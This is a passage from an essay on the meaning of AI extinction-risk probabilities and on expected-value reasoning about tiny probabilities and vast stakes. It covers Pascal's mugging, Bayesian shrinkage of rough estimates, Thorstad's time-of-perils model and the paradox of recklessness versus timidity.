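Unrestricted development may also impose a risk of death on people without their agreement. If some citizens can reasonably reject a 10% estimate as grounds for a ban, others can reasonably reject an estimate near zero as grounds for going ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Many liberals share that presumption, but it only determines who has to make the case and doesn't change the size of the risk.

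They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on the essay asks how they can know this if such estimates are so unreliable. The commenter would accept policies that help if the risk is negligible, but wants them to help if it is high as well.

The second part of the argument may ask for too much. Criminal courts imprison people without using a reference class or a formula. A jury hears evidence, listens to both sides challenge it and judges informally how likely guilt is. But a defendant can challenge the evidence, which isn't possible when a forecaster gives a figure of 10% without any reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor make a modest version of this point when they ask forecasters to publish their reasoning and call surveys that report only aggregate results misinformative. That request is reasonable even if their case against using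 the numbers at all is too strong.

Another commenter points out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. Suppose a huge asteroid were heading for the Earth and people were certain to deflect it. The probability of extinction would be close to zero, yet cancelling the deflection would be a terrible mistake. One can estimate the danger from asteroids and climate change if nobody acts, but AI has no obvious equivalent, since companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them.

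An analyst can use probabilities to compare two particular policies, for example by estimating a 12% risk under existing law and 10% under a proposed one. So the commenter's conclusion that probabilities are useless here doesn't follow. But a government can't tell from a p(doom) of 12% alone whether the new law would help.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Chugg and Masrani think the numbers are uninformative for private purposes too. They debated the question with Liron Shapira, the host of another podcast, in November 2024. In *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, Shapira, influenced by Yudkowsky, defends the Bayesian side, while Chugg and Masrani draw on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch.

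In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani quotes Popper's central argument that people cannot predict the course of history. Popper reasons that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that people cannot predict what they will later discover, since anyone who could describe a discovery fully would already have made it. If this is right, it applies especially to AI, where so much depends on what researchers learn about building and controlling it.

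Popper's premise is about the content of discoveries, but people can often predict broad results without knowing that content. A doctor can expect better cancer treatments in 2040 without being able to describe one. Tetlock's specialists did not know in 1988 and 1997 what decisions and technical advances would follow, but they still forecast which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over the next 25 years. Popper's argument works better against detailed predictions. It also has some force when the result depends on one missing discovery, such as a reliable way of choosing an AI system's objectives, because nobody can tell how close anyone is to finding an unknown method.

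Masrani also objects to using numbers as arguments. He researches Bayesian methods in machine learning and has no objection to Bayesian statistics, but he wants real or simulated data to constrain the probabilities. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he quotes Ord's starting point, the overall expert view that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he too is an expert and puts the chance at 0.00001%. A heckler then claims to be a greater expert and says the chance is more than a thousand times Ord's. Masrani thinks listeners learn nothing from this exchange, because anyone could defend any number in the same way.

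Coherence rules out the heckler's probability, which would be above 500, but allows the other two. Evidence can still favor one of them. AI progress since Ord wrote fits one in two far better than 0.00001%, so the two numbers were not equally meaningless, even though neither was calculated. Masrani could reply that the credit belongs to the reasons behind Ord's number, and that Ord should have started with those reasons.

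Alexander treats an expert's probability as a pointer to the reasons behind it. He argues that saying the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% is the same kind of statement as saying that climatologists believe in global warming. The comparison is weak because climatologists largely agree, while AI experts disagree so widely that someone who looked up the reasons behind their estimates would find opposing arguments. In a comment collected in *All of ben_chugg's Comments + Replies*, Chugg says he would rather evaluate people's arguments directly than rely on their past forecasts.

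### Deciding without a probability

People who reject the numbers still have to make decisions. Masrani thinks up possible actions, criticises each one as severely as possible, and chooses whichever survives best. When a friend asked him whether to quit a job, he asked about working part-time, taking leave or changing whatever was wrong with the job, whereas an expected-value calculation would have compared only quitting and staying. This was good advice, since a new option can be worth more than a better estimate of the old ones. But a calculation can include the new options too.

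The two sides disagree more sharply about an example of Alexander's that Masrani quotes. NASA tells the president that a flying saucer will land within 24 hours. The president has no model of alien behaviour but would probably still put the military on alert, and he would not alert banana plantations. Alexander says this implies that the president thinks the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

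Masrani denies that any probability is involved. He thinks the president would consider alerting the plantations, see that it wouldn't accomplish anything, and drop the idea. But alerting them would accomplish a good deal if the aliens had come for bananas. The criticism succeeds only because that is very improbable, which means the president has compared probabilities without using numbers.

However, we can't infer a specific probability from the president's decision. Suppose an alert costs 1 unit and would prevent 1,000 units of damage if the aliens attacked. A president who compares expected costs and benefits will order the alert if he thinks the chance of attack is above 0.1%. From the order, we can infer that his estimate is above 0.1%, but it could be 1% or 60%. If he is guarding against the worst case he can imagine, we can't infer even that.

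People who refuse to give a number avoid committing to a precise estimate, but they usually still commit to a rough one. Someone who opposes an AI safety law because it costs too much is treating the risk as too small, or the law as too ineffective, to justify the cost. Masrani's opponent in *Probabilities Without Measurements* argues that since credences influence decisions anyway, people should try to make them as accurate as possible. The example is whether to pack an umbrella, where people soon see whether it rains and can correct a bad estimate. Nobody could correct an estimate after extinction, so trying to make it accurate may do less good.

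Some researchers study the danger without estimating its size. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine what would have to go wrong between an initial failure and a permanent catastrophe. They ask for separate evidence that harm would spread, that people would fail to stop it and that survivors would fail to recover. They describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, but note that neither has an agreed measure. They give no probability of extinction. Such an analysis can show where a safeguard would help, but not whether a government with a limited budget should spend more on AI or on pandemics, because that requires some comparison of the sizes of the risks.

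### A range instead of a number

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a LessWrong post, supports quantifying uncertainty but argues that the probability that a bridge will collapse differs structurally from a p(doom) of 15%. "Non-canonical" is a mathematician's term for something that depends on an arbitrary choice. An imprecise probability allows for this by representing a person's credence as a set of numbers, all of which they consider reasonable. A range may be enough if a decision depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls.

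Suppose a government thinks the risk of extinction this century is somewhere between 0.1% and 20%, and won't narrow it further. It is considering two measures, each of which would cut the risk by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, either measure would save 800,000 lives in expectation at the low end of the range and 160 million at the high end. The government will pay up to $100,000 per life. (These figures are invented.)

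| Cost of the measure | Cost per life if the risk is 0.1% | Cost per life if the risk is 20% | Worth it if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $12,500 | $62.50 | 0.0125% |
| $10 trillion | $12.5 million | $62,500 | 12.5% |

The $10 billion measure is worth buying at any probability in the range, so the government can buy it without agreeing on one. The $10 trillion measure is worth buying at 20% but not at 0.1%. Choosing a single probability would give a definite answer, but someone who chose 10% would reject the measure and someone who chose 15% would accept it, and the government's evidence doesn't favour either choice.

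A commenter on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* thinks decision makers often don't need the starting probability. If a bill would halve the danger, an official wants to halve it whether the estimate is 27.45% or some other figure. The commenter recommends robust decision-making, a family of methods that look for policies that do acceptably well across many possible futures. This reasoning works when the measure is cheap, like the $10 billion one above, but the starting probability matters when the cost is high, because halving a tiny risk may not be worth $10 trillion.

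For the open case, the government needs an extra rule. It could treat either choice as permissible, or it could judge each option by its worst expected result within the range. In this example, the second rule means assuming a risk of 20% and buying the measure. The decision then depends on the top of the range. If the government had set the top at 10%, it would have rejected the measure under the same rule. The ends of a range can be as arbitrary as a single number, though this matters only when a threshold falls near them.

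New evidence doesn't necessarily narrow a range either. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would move the ends of this range to 1% and 71%, making it much wider in percentage points. To narrow it, the government would need evidence against one of the views that produced the two ends.

### Probability and confidence

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how officials use intelligence estimates, keep a single probability but report confidence separately, because two risks of 5% can call for different policies if one estimate is much firmer than the other. They divide confidence into how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the evidence behind AI risk forecasts is weak and that reasonable people disagree widely about the risk.

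A forecaster can say 5% and then explain that the evidence is poor. This is compatible with Alexander's view that a probability doesn't have to show how much information lies behind it. Saying in what way the evidence is weak also avoids a new version of Kent's problem, because "low confidence" on its own is as vague as "serious possibility".

The distinction matters most in deciding whether to wait. Low confidence in an estimate is a reason to delay only if better information is likely to arrive before it is too late to act. Suppose astronomers give a newly discovered asteroid a 5% chance of hitting the Earth in 30 years, and observations next month will almost settle the matter. It makes sense to wait a month before spending billions. A 5% estimate of the risk from AI may rest on far worse evidence, but that doesn't make waiting more attractive. Even answers to the best questions from the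 eight-week study of sceptics and concerned experts would probably leave most of their disagreement in place.

### Cluelessness and unawareness

Doubt about whether a policy raises or lowers a risk is more troubling than a wide range of estimates for the risk's size. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two forms of this doubt, which she calls simple and complex cluelessness. Helping someone across the road is a simple case. It slightly changes the timing of later events, and so might change which children are conceived and everything they later do. The effects could be enormous, but there is no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones, so Greaves thinks people can reasonably treat the unknown effects as cancelling out.

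In complex cases, there are reasons on each side and no obvious way to weigh them. Carl Sagan warned that technology able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. A law that slows down AI companies in one country might give researchers time to make systems safer, or it might hand the lead to less careful developers elsewhere. Someone might think the law could do anything from lowering the risk by 2 percentage points to raising it by 1. A large enough risk would justify the $10 trillion measure, which was at least certain to help, but no level of risk would settle the case for this law, because its possible harm might grow along with its possible benefit.

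Unawareness is a deeper problem, because it concerns possibilities nobody has thought of. A person living in 1200 could not have given the internet even a low probability, because they had no concept of it. Someone estimating AI risk today can include a probability for "something else", but has little basis for choosing it. Unknown dangers would raise the risk, and unknown safeguards would lower it. In essays published in 2025, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people cannot assume such unknowns balance out, and that this undermines claims that particular actions will make the long-run future better overall.

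The problem is smaller for narrower questions. Someone who asks whether screening orders for synthetic DNA would reduce the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2035 has to consider one kind of disaster and nine years of unexpected events, which is far less than they would have to consider to judge whether screening would improve the next million years.

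## Multiplying the probability by the stakes

The benefits of screening DNA orders over the next nine years alone might justify the cost. The full value of screening depends greatly on whether we also count the people who would never be born if humanity died out.

### Lives now and lives to come

The best-known calculation that counts them comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential risk prevention as global priority* (2013). He takes 10¹⁶, or 10 quadrillion, as a conservative number of future lives, ignoring space colonies and minds that run on computers. A population of one billion people who each live for 100 years would reach that total in a billion years. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so cutting the risk by that much is worth

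10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸,

or 100 million lives in expectation. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the same cut is worth 80 lives.

| Cut in risk | Counting 8 billion present lives | Counting 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | 1 trillion |
| One millionth of a percentage point | 80 | 100 million |

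Suppose donors can save a life for $5,000 by other means (a price chosen for illustration). If only present lives count, cutting existential risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth up to $4 billion, and Bostrom's tiny cut is worth up to $400,000. If future lives count equally, the tiny cut is worth up to $500 billion.

Present lives alone are therefore enough to justify spending a few billion dollars on a risk of a few per cent. A programme can cut a 5% risk by 0.01 percentage points by removing only one part in 500 of it, but the same cut to a 0.05% risk requires removing a fifth of it, which is much harder. Anyone who counts only present lives therefore needs to know which figure is closer to the truth. If 10¹⁶ future lives are also counted, removing one part in 500 of even a 0.05% risk is worth 10 billion lives, so the spending looks justified at either figure.

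Counting future lives also changes which disasters seem most important to prevent. Suppose a pandemic has a 10% chance of killing a billion people, and some other hazard has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. Preventing the pandemic saves 100 million present lives in expectation, compared with 8 million for the other hazard. If we also count 10¹⁶ future lives, preventing the other hazard matters far more, unless the pandemic could also prevent those lives.

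Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) debated this in a recorded conversation on existential risk. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, said that nobody fully understands why living standards rose so sharply after the Industrial Revolution, so a big enough shock might end that growth permanently. If the pandemic had a 1% chance of doing so, the two hazards would threaten the future equally (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.1%). Yudkowsky answered that a disaster with a 90% chance of depriving humanity of its future is still 90 times as bad as one with a 1% chance.

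Karnofsky also called the number of future people guesswork, and doubted that causing someone to exist is as good as saving a life. Yudkowsky didn't treat the two as equal either, but he thought they differed by less than a factor of ten. That difference would still leave at least 10 million of Bostrom's 100 million lives. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people would count only the 80 lives.

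Some estimates of the future are much larger than Bostrom's conservative one. Discussing a figure of 10⁵⁴ people, the journalist Dylan Matthews objected that nobody knows whether an AI risk charity cuts the danger by one part in 10¹⁷ or by vastly less. One part in 10¹⁷ would be worth 10³⁷ lives, while one part in 10⁶⁰ would be worth a millionth of a life. Scott Alexander, replying on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, accepted that such arguments are shaky but said that people concerned about AI risk don't depend on them or use them very often.

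### A demand for five dollars

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, about 7.6 trillion levels high. 3^^^^3 is larger still. Almost anyone would refuse to pay, but if the chance that the threat is real is even slightly above one in 3^^^^3, the expected number of deaths from refusing is more than one.

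The name comes from Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. A common reply is that there might equally be a god who rewards only atheists. Commenters tried a similar reply to the mugger, saying that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as refusing. Another commenter pointed out that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance. When the stakes are this large, even a tiny difference in probability between the two possibilities decides the answer.

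Giving complicated stories a low prior doesn't help either. A standard way to do this is to halve the prior for every extra bit, or yes-or-no choice, needed to describe the hypothesis, so that 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable. But a short description can specify a gigantic number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Even without a mugger, the sum of the expected values of all such possibilities would not converge. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would neglect everything on Earth for the sake of absurdly unlikely possibilities, and he said he had no satisfactory solution.

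Pascal's mugging needs enormous numbers. In Bostrom's version, written for a philosophy journal, the mugger offers a quintillion (10¹⁸) days of happiness. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky says he would put the chance that a random person has such powers below one in 10¹⁸. He also complains that people now use the term for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whether or not its probability is low.

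The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, *Pascal's mugging*, compares work on existential risk to voting. A single voter is very unlikely to decide an election, but few people think of voting as a mugging. If 800,000 donors each give $5,000 to the $4 billion programme described above, each donor cuts the chance of extinction by about one in 8 billion, which is tiny only because the effect is divided among so many donors. Each donation still saves one person alive today in expectation, because the programme as a whole saves 800,000.

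The comparison doesn't cover every appeal to the future. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and supports the request with plausible claims about humanity's long-term prospects. If buying the pint had one chance in 10¹⁵ of preventing extinction, and 10¹⁶ future lives were at stake, it would save ten lives in expectation. The natural answer is that refusing might prevent extinction just as easily. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The case for a safety programme needs evidence that the programme's effects don't cancel out in the same way.

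### Ways to refuse

One way to refuse the mugger is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose N lives are worth N/(N + 10¹²), which rises almost in proportion to N at first but never reaches 1. Then a tiny chance of saving the lives the mugger threatens is worth almost nothing, however many there are. On this scale, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ cut in existential risk is worth as much as saving about 10,000 lives when few are at stake, instead of 100 million.

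Because the ceiling makes 10⁵⁴ lives worth hardly more than 10¹⁶, this scale strangely ranks 10¹⁶ lives for certain above a 99.9% chance of 10⁵⁴. The constant 10¹² is also arbitrary. If it were 10²⁰, the mugger would still get nothing, but Bostrom's 100 million would barely change.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability instead. Very few people can each hold the fate of N others in their hands, so the prior for being in that position should fall roughly as 1/N. If the mugger then produces evidence with a likelihood ratio of L, the expected number of lives at stake is about

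(1/N) × L × N = L.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million would justify acting as if a million lives were at stake, whether the mugger claims a billion or 3^^^^3.

*Pascal's Muggle* describes Yudkowsky's main worry about this penalty. The mugger now offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) and tears open the sky to prove his powers. The person still refuses, because nothing a human could see would overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, and it would always be more likely that their brain had malfunctioned. Later, a colleague finds simple equations that perfectly explain dark energy. The person rejects those too, because they imply that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

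Stakes small enough to fit inside the known universe don't cause this problem. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that the 100 billion people born so far are responsible for it. He gives being in that position a prior probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Human eyes send the brain around a million bits a second. For Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, the same calculation gives a prior of about 1 in 10,000, which ordinary evidence about nuclear weapons or pathogens could overcome.

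Another proposal is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong post, looks for a principled reason to do so but says the cut-off remains somewhat arbitrary. A cut-off causes a worse problem when many people act together. If it is one in a million, each of the 800,000 donors should ignore their one-in-8-billion effect on the risk and keep their money, although together they would save 800,000 lives.

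### Shrinking a rough estimate

Karnofsky's answer to the mugger is that people shouldn't take rough estimates at face value. His *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) begins with the website BeerAdvocate, which rates each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Three five-star reviews therefore give a beer only 3.97 stars, while a hundred give it 4.88.

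For charities, he combines a prior for how much good an action does with an estimate that has a known margin of error, and weights each by the inverse of its variance. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is X with an error of e, the adjusted value is

X/(1 + e²).

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5, while the same estimate with an error of 10 shrinks to 0.1. If the error is as large as the estimate X, the result is X/(1 + X²), so the mugger's larger claims shrink to smaller values. An estimate of 1,000, for example, shrinks to about 0.001.

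*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a good reason to adjust even unbiased estimates. People who choose the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, because they tend to pick one whose error happened to be favourable. If ten programmes are all worth nothing, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average.

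Karnofsky thinks rough discounts are often far too small. Someone who assumes a 99.99% chance that an estimate of X is worthless still values the action at 0.0001X, which grows without limit as X grows. He criticised Ord's paper on particle colliders for a discount of this kind. The paper argued that a 90% chance of being mistaken would still leave the risk a hundred times the official figure.

Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates. Someone who scores 150 on one IQ test, for example, will probably score lower on another. But he said that the normal distribution (the bell curve) and the log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) were both the wrong prior for Pascal's mugging and the collider. Karnofsky thought these distributions were more reasonable than Ord did, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on them.

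The figure of 0.001 does depend on them. A normal distribution makes extreme values almost impossible. In Karnofsky's example, the prior chance that an action is worth 1,000 or more is below one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the prior effectively rules out the claim before any evidence is considered.

Suppose instead that there is one chance in 1,000 that the action belongs to a rare class whose values have a standard deviation of 1,000. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 barely changes that chance, because either class could easily produce such a rough estimate. But if the action is in the rare class, its adjusted value is 500, so the overall value is about 0.45, or 450 times Karnofsky's figure. Karnofsky's post does not include this test.

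If the chance of belonging to a rare class stays at one in 1,000 however large the class's values are, larger claims are worth more even after the adjustment. A claim of a million is worth about 450 when the error and the spread of the rare class are also a million. This growth stops only if the chance falls at least as fast as the claim rises, as it does under Hanson's penalty. Karnofsky's formula therefore solves the mugging only with a further assumption about how rare enormous effects are.

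His advice about ordinary estimates still holds despite this objection. A hundred independent estimates that average 10, each with an error of 10, have a combined error of 1, so together they shrink to 5, while a single one would shrink to 0.1. If all hundred rely on the same doubtful assumption, they are little better than one. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* is a long reply on LessWrong, and Karnofsky accepts the claim in its title. He thinks the adjustment defeats only charities that rely on the size of the stakes and have no strong argument that they can make a difference.

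### If every century is dangerous

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to last for ten million centuries, and avoiding one catastrophe doesn't prevent later ones. If the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, the chance of lasting that long is less than 1 in 10⁴³⁰⁰⁰. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of blog posts about how people inflate the value of reducing these risks, starts from Bostrom's passage.

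His simplest model has the same risk r in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

Every term includes one factor of (1 − r) for the present century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f changes that factor to (1 − r + fr) and leaves the others alone. The total becomes v(1 − r + fr)/r, and subtracting the original total leaves a gain of

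frv/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains a tenth of one century's value, whether the risk is 20% or 1%. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only one century's value.

This can still be a large gain. If a century's value is eight billion lives and the risk per century is 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, gains 800 million lives, compared with 160 million if we count only people alive today. But counting every future generation multiplies the benefit by only 1/r, or five, in this model, compared with 1.25 million in Bostrom's calculation.

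The model is awkward for people who think both that the risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value, because the higher the risk in later centuries, the less there is to gain by surviving this one. If the risk is 20%, removing one percentage point eliminates a twentieth of it and gains 0.05v. If the risk is 1%, removing one percentage point eliminates all of it and gains v.

The result changes if later centuries are more valuable, perhaps because people settle other planets. If the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v and so on, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains fv/r. With a 20% risk, that is five times as much as before, but still far from astronomical. A measure that lasts is also worth more than one that helps for a single century. If every century is worth v, lowering the risk from 20% to 18% in all of them gains 0.56v, compared with 0.1v for lowering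 it in this century alone.

The main reply is that the risk will fall. On this view, humanity entered a "time of perils" when its weapons became powerful enough to destroy it, and will leave it once people have learned to control those weapons or have spread far enough that no single disaster can kill everyone. People who worry mainly about AI often expect one dangerous transition, after which safe AI systems would help prevent other catastrophes.

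Suppose the risk is 20% a century during the time of perils and 0.01% a century afterwards. The 0.01% is about the upper limit on the risk of natural extinction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated from the survival of the genus *Homo*. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| How long the 20% risk lasts | Gain |
|---|---|
| This century only | 200v |
| 10 centuries | 27v |
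| 20 centuries | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v |
| Forever | 0.1v |

The gain is astronomical only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is extremely low. If the risk drops to 1% after this century instead of 0.01%, the gain is only 2v. Better institutions might reduce the risk from 20% to 1%, but reducing it to 0.01% would require controlling every dangerous technology anyone invents for thousands of years.

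Thorstad thinks the time of perils is not very plausible and that its supporters haven't given enough evidence for it. They can answer that even a small credence is enough. With a 1% credence in the first row of the table and 99% in the last, the expected gain is about 2.1v, some twenty times the gain without the time of perils. But nearly all of that gain comes from a possibility that someone with these credences considers 99% likely to be false. Anyone who accepts this reasoning at 1% needs to say whether they would also accept it at one in a billion if the future at stake were larger.

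### Recklessness or timidity

There are good arguments for taking some long shots. In *On expected utility, part 2*, Carlsmith defends the gamble in the earlier example of two charities, where the choice is between a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and saving one person for certain. Suppose the one person would be chosen at random from the same 1,000. Each of them would then have a 0.1% chance of living under the safe option and a 1% chance under the gamble, so all of them would prefer the gamble.

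Carlsmith also builds the gamble out of coin flips. Someone who is indifferent between saving one life for certain and an even chance of saving two should also be indifferent between saving two for certain and an even chance of saving four. After seven such steps, they should be indifferent between saving one life for certain and a 0.8% chance of saving 128, which is clearly worse than a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Carlsmith points out that if value has no ceiling, the same argument leads to accepting any probability, however small, for a large enough prize, which is one reason he is interested in ceilings.

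The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas turn this kind of chain into a formal result in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Suppose someone can save 1,000 lives for certain. They are then offered a series of trades, each of which lowers the chance of success by 1% of its current value and multiplies the number of lives saved by as much as they like. Each trade looks excellent, but after they accept 2,500, the chance of success is about one in 80 billion.

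Beckstead and Thomas call a person who accepts every trade reckless, because they give up a certain good for a minute chance of an enormous one. A person who refuses at some point is timid, because no prize, however large, would compensate them for a slight drop in its probability. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who denies this may pay for a series of trades that leaves them with the option they started with and less money.

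*The train to crazy town*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example of recklessness from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Pressing a button has a 51% chance of doubling all the good in existence and a 49% chance of destroying the world. One press multiplies the expected good by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so a person who maximises expected value presses it and has the same reason to press it again. After ten presses, the expected good has risen by 22%, but the chance that the world still exists is 0.12%.

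Timidity has its own problems, which Hayden Wilkinson sets out in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. One is that people's choices can depend on distant events that they can't affect. The earlier scale, on which N lives are worth N/(N + 10¹²), shows this when it covers all the lives in the universe. If a government must choose between adding a trillion lives for certain and an even chance of adding four trillion or none, it needs to know how many others have ever lived. If there have been none, the certain trillion is better, because it is worth 0.5 and the gamble is worth 0.4. If ten trillion others have lived in some remote galaxy, the gamble is better, because it brings the total value to 0.921 and the certain trillion brings it to 0.917.

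Some people accept recklessness in theory but deny that it ever requires them to pay a mugger. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that, given Beckstead and Thomas's result, the most promising way to justify refusing is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It concedes that some long shots would still be worth taking, and that new evidence could make a huge effect more credible. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) considers a different defence, in which Pascal blocks some muggings, but not all, by planning ahead for his own mistakes about expected value.

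*The train to crazy town* rejects an assumption behind the whole dispute, that every pair of options can be ranked. It uses the economist Tyler Cowen's argument that if a theory ranks every pair and counts welfare at all, either enough extra welfare eventually outweighs everything else or extra welfare eventually stops mattering. The writer is more than 60% confident that people should give up the demand for a complete ranking and accept that some values can't be compared. They could still add up lives when choosing between two hospital programmes. But a government choosing between curing a disease today and a one-in-a-billion chance of securing a vast future might find that neither option was better and that they weren't equally good either.
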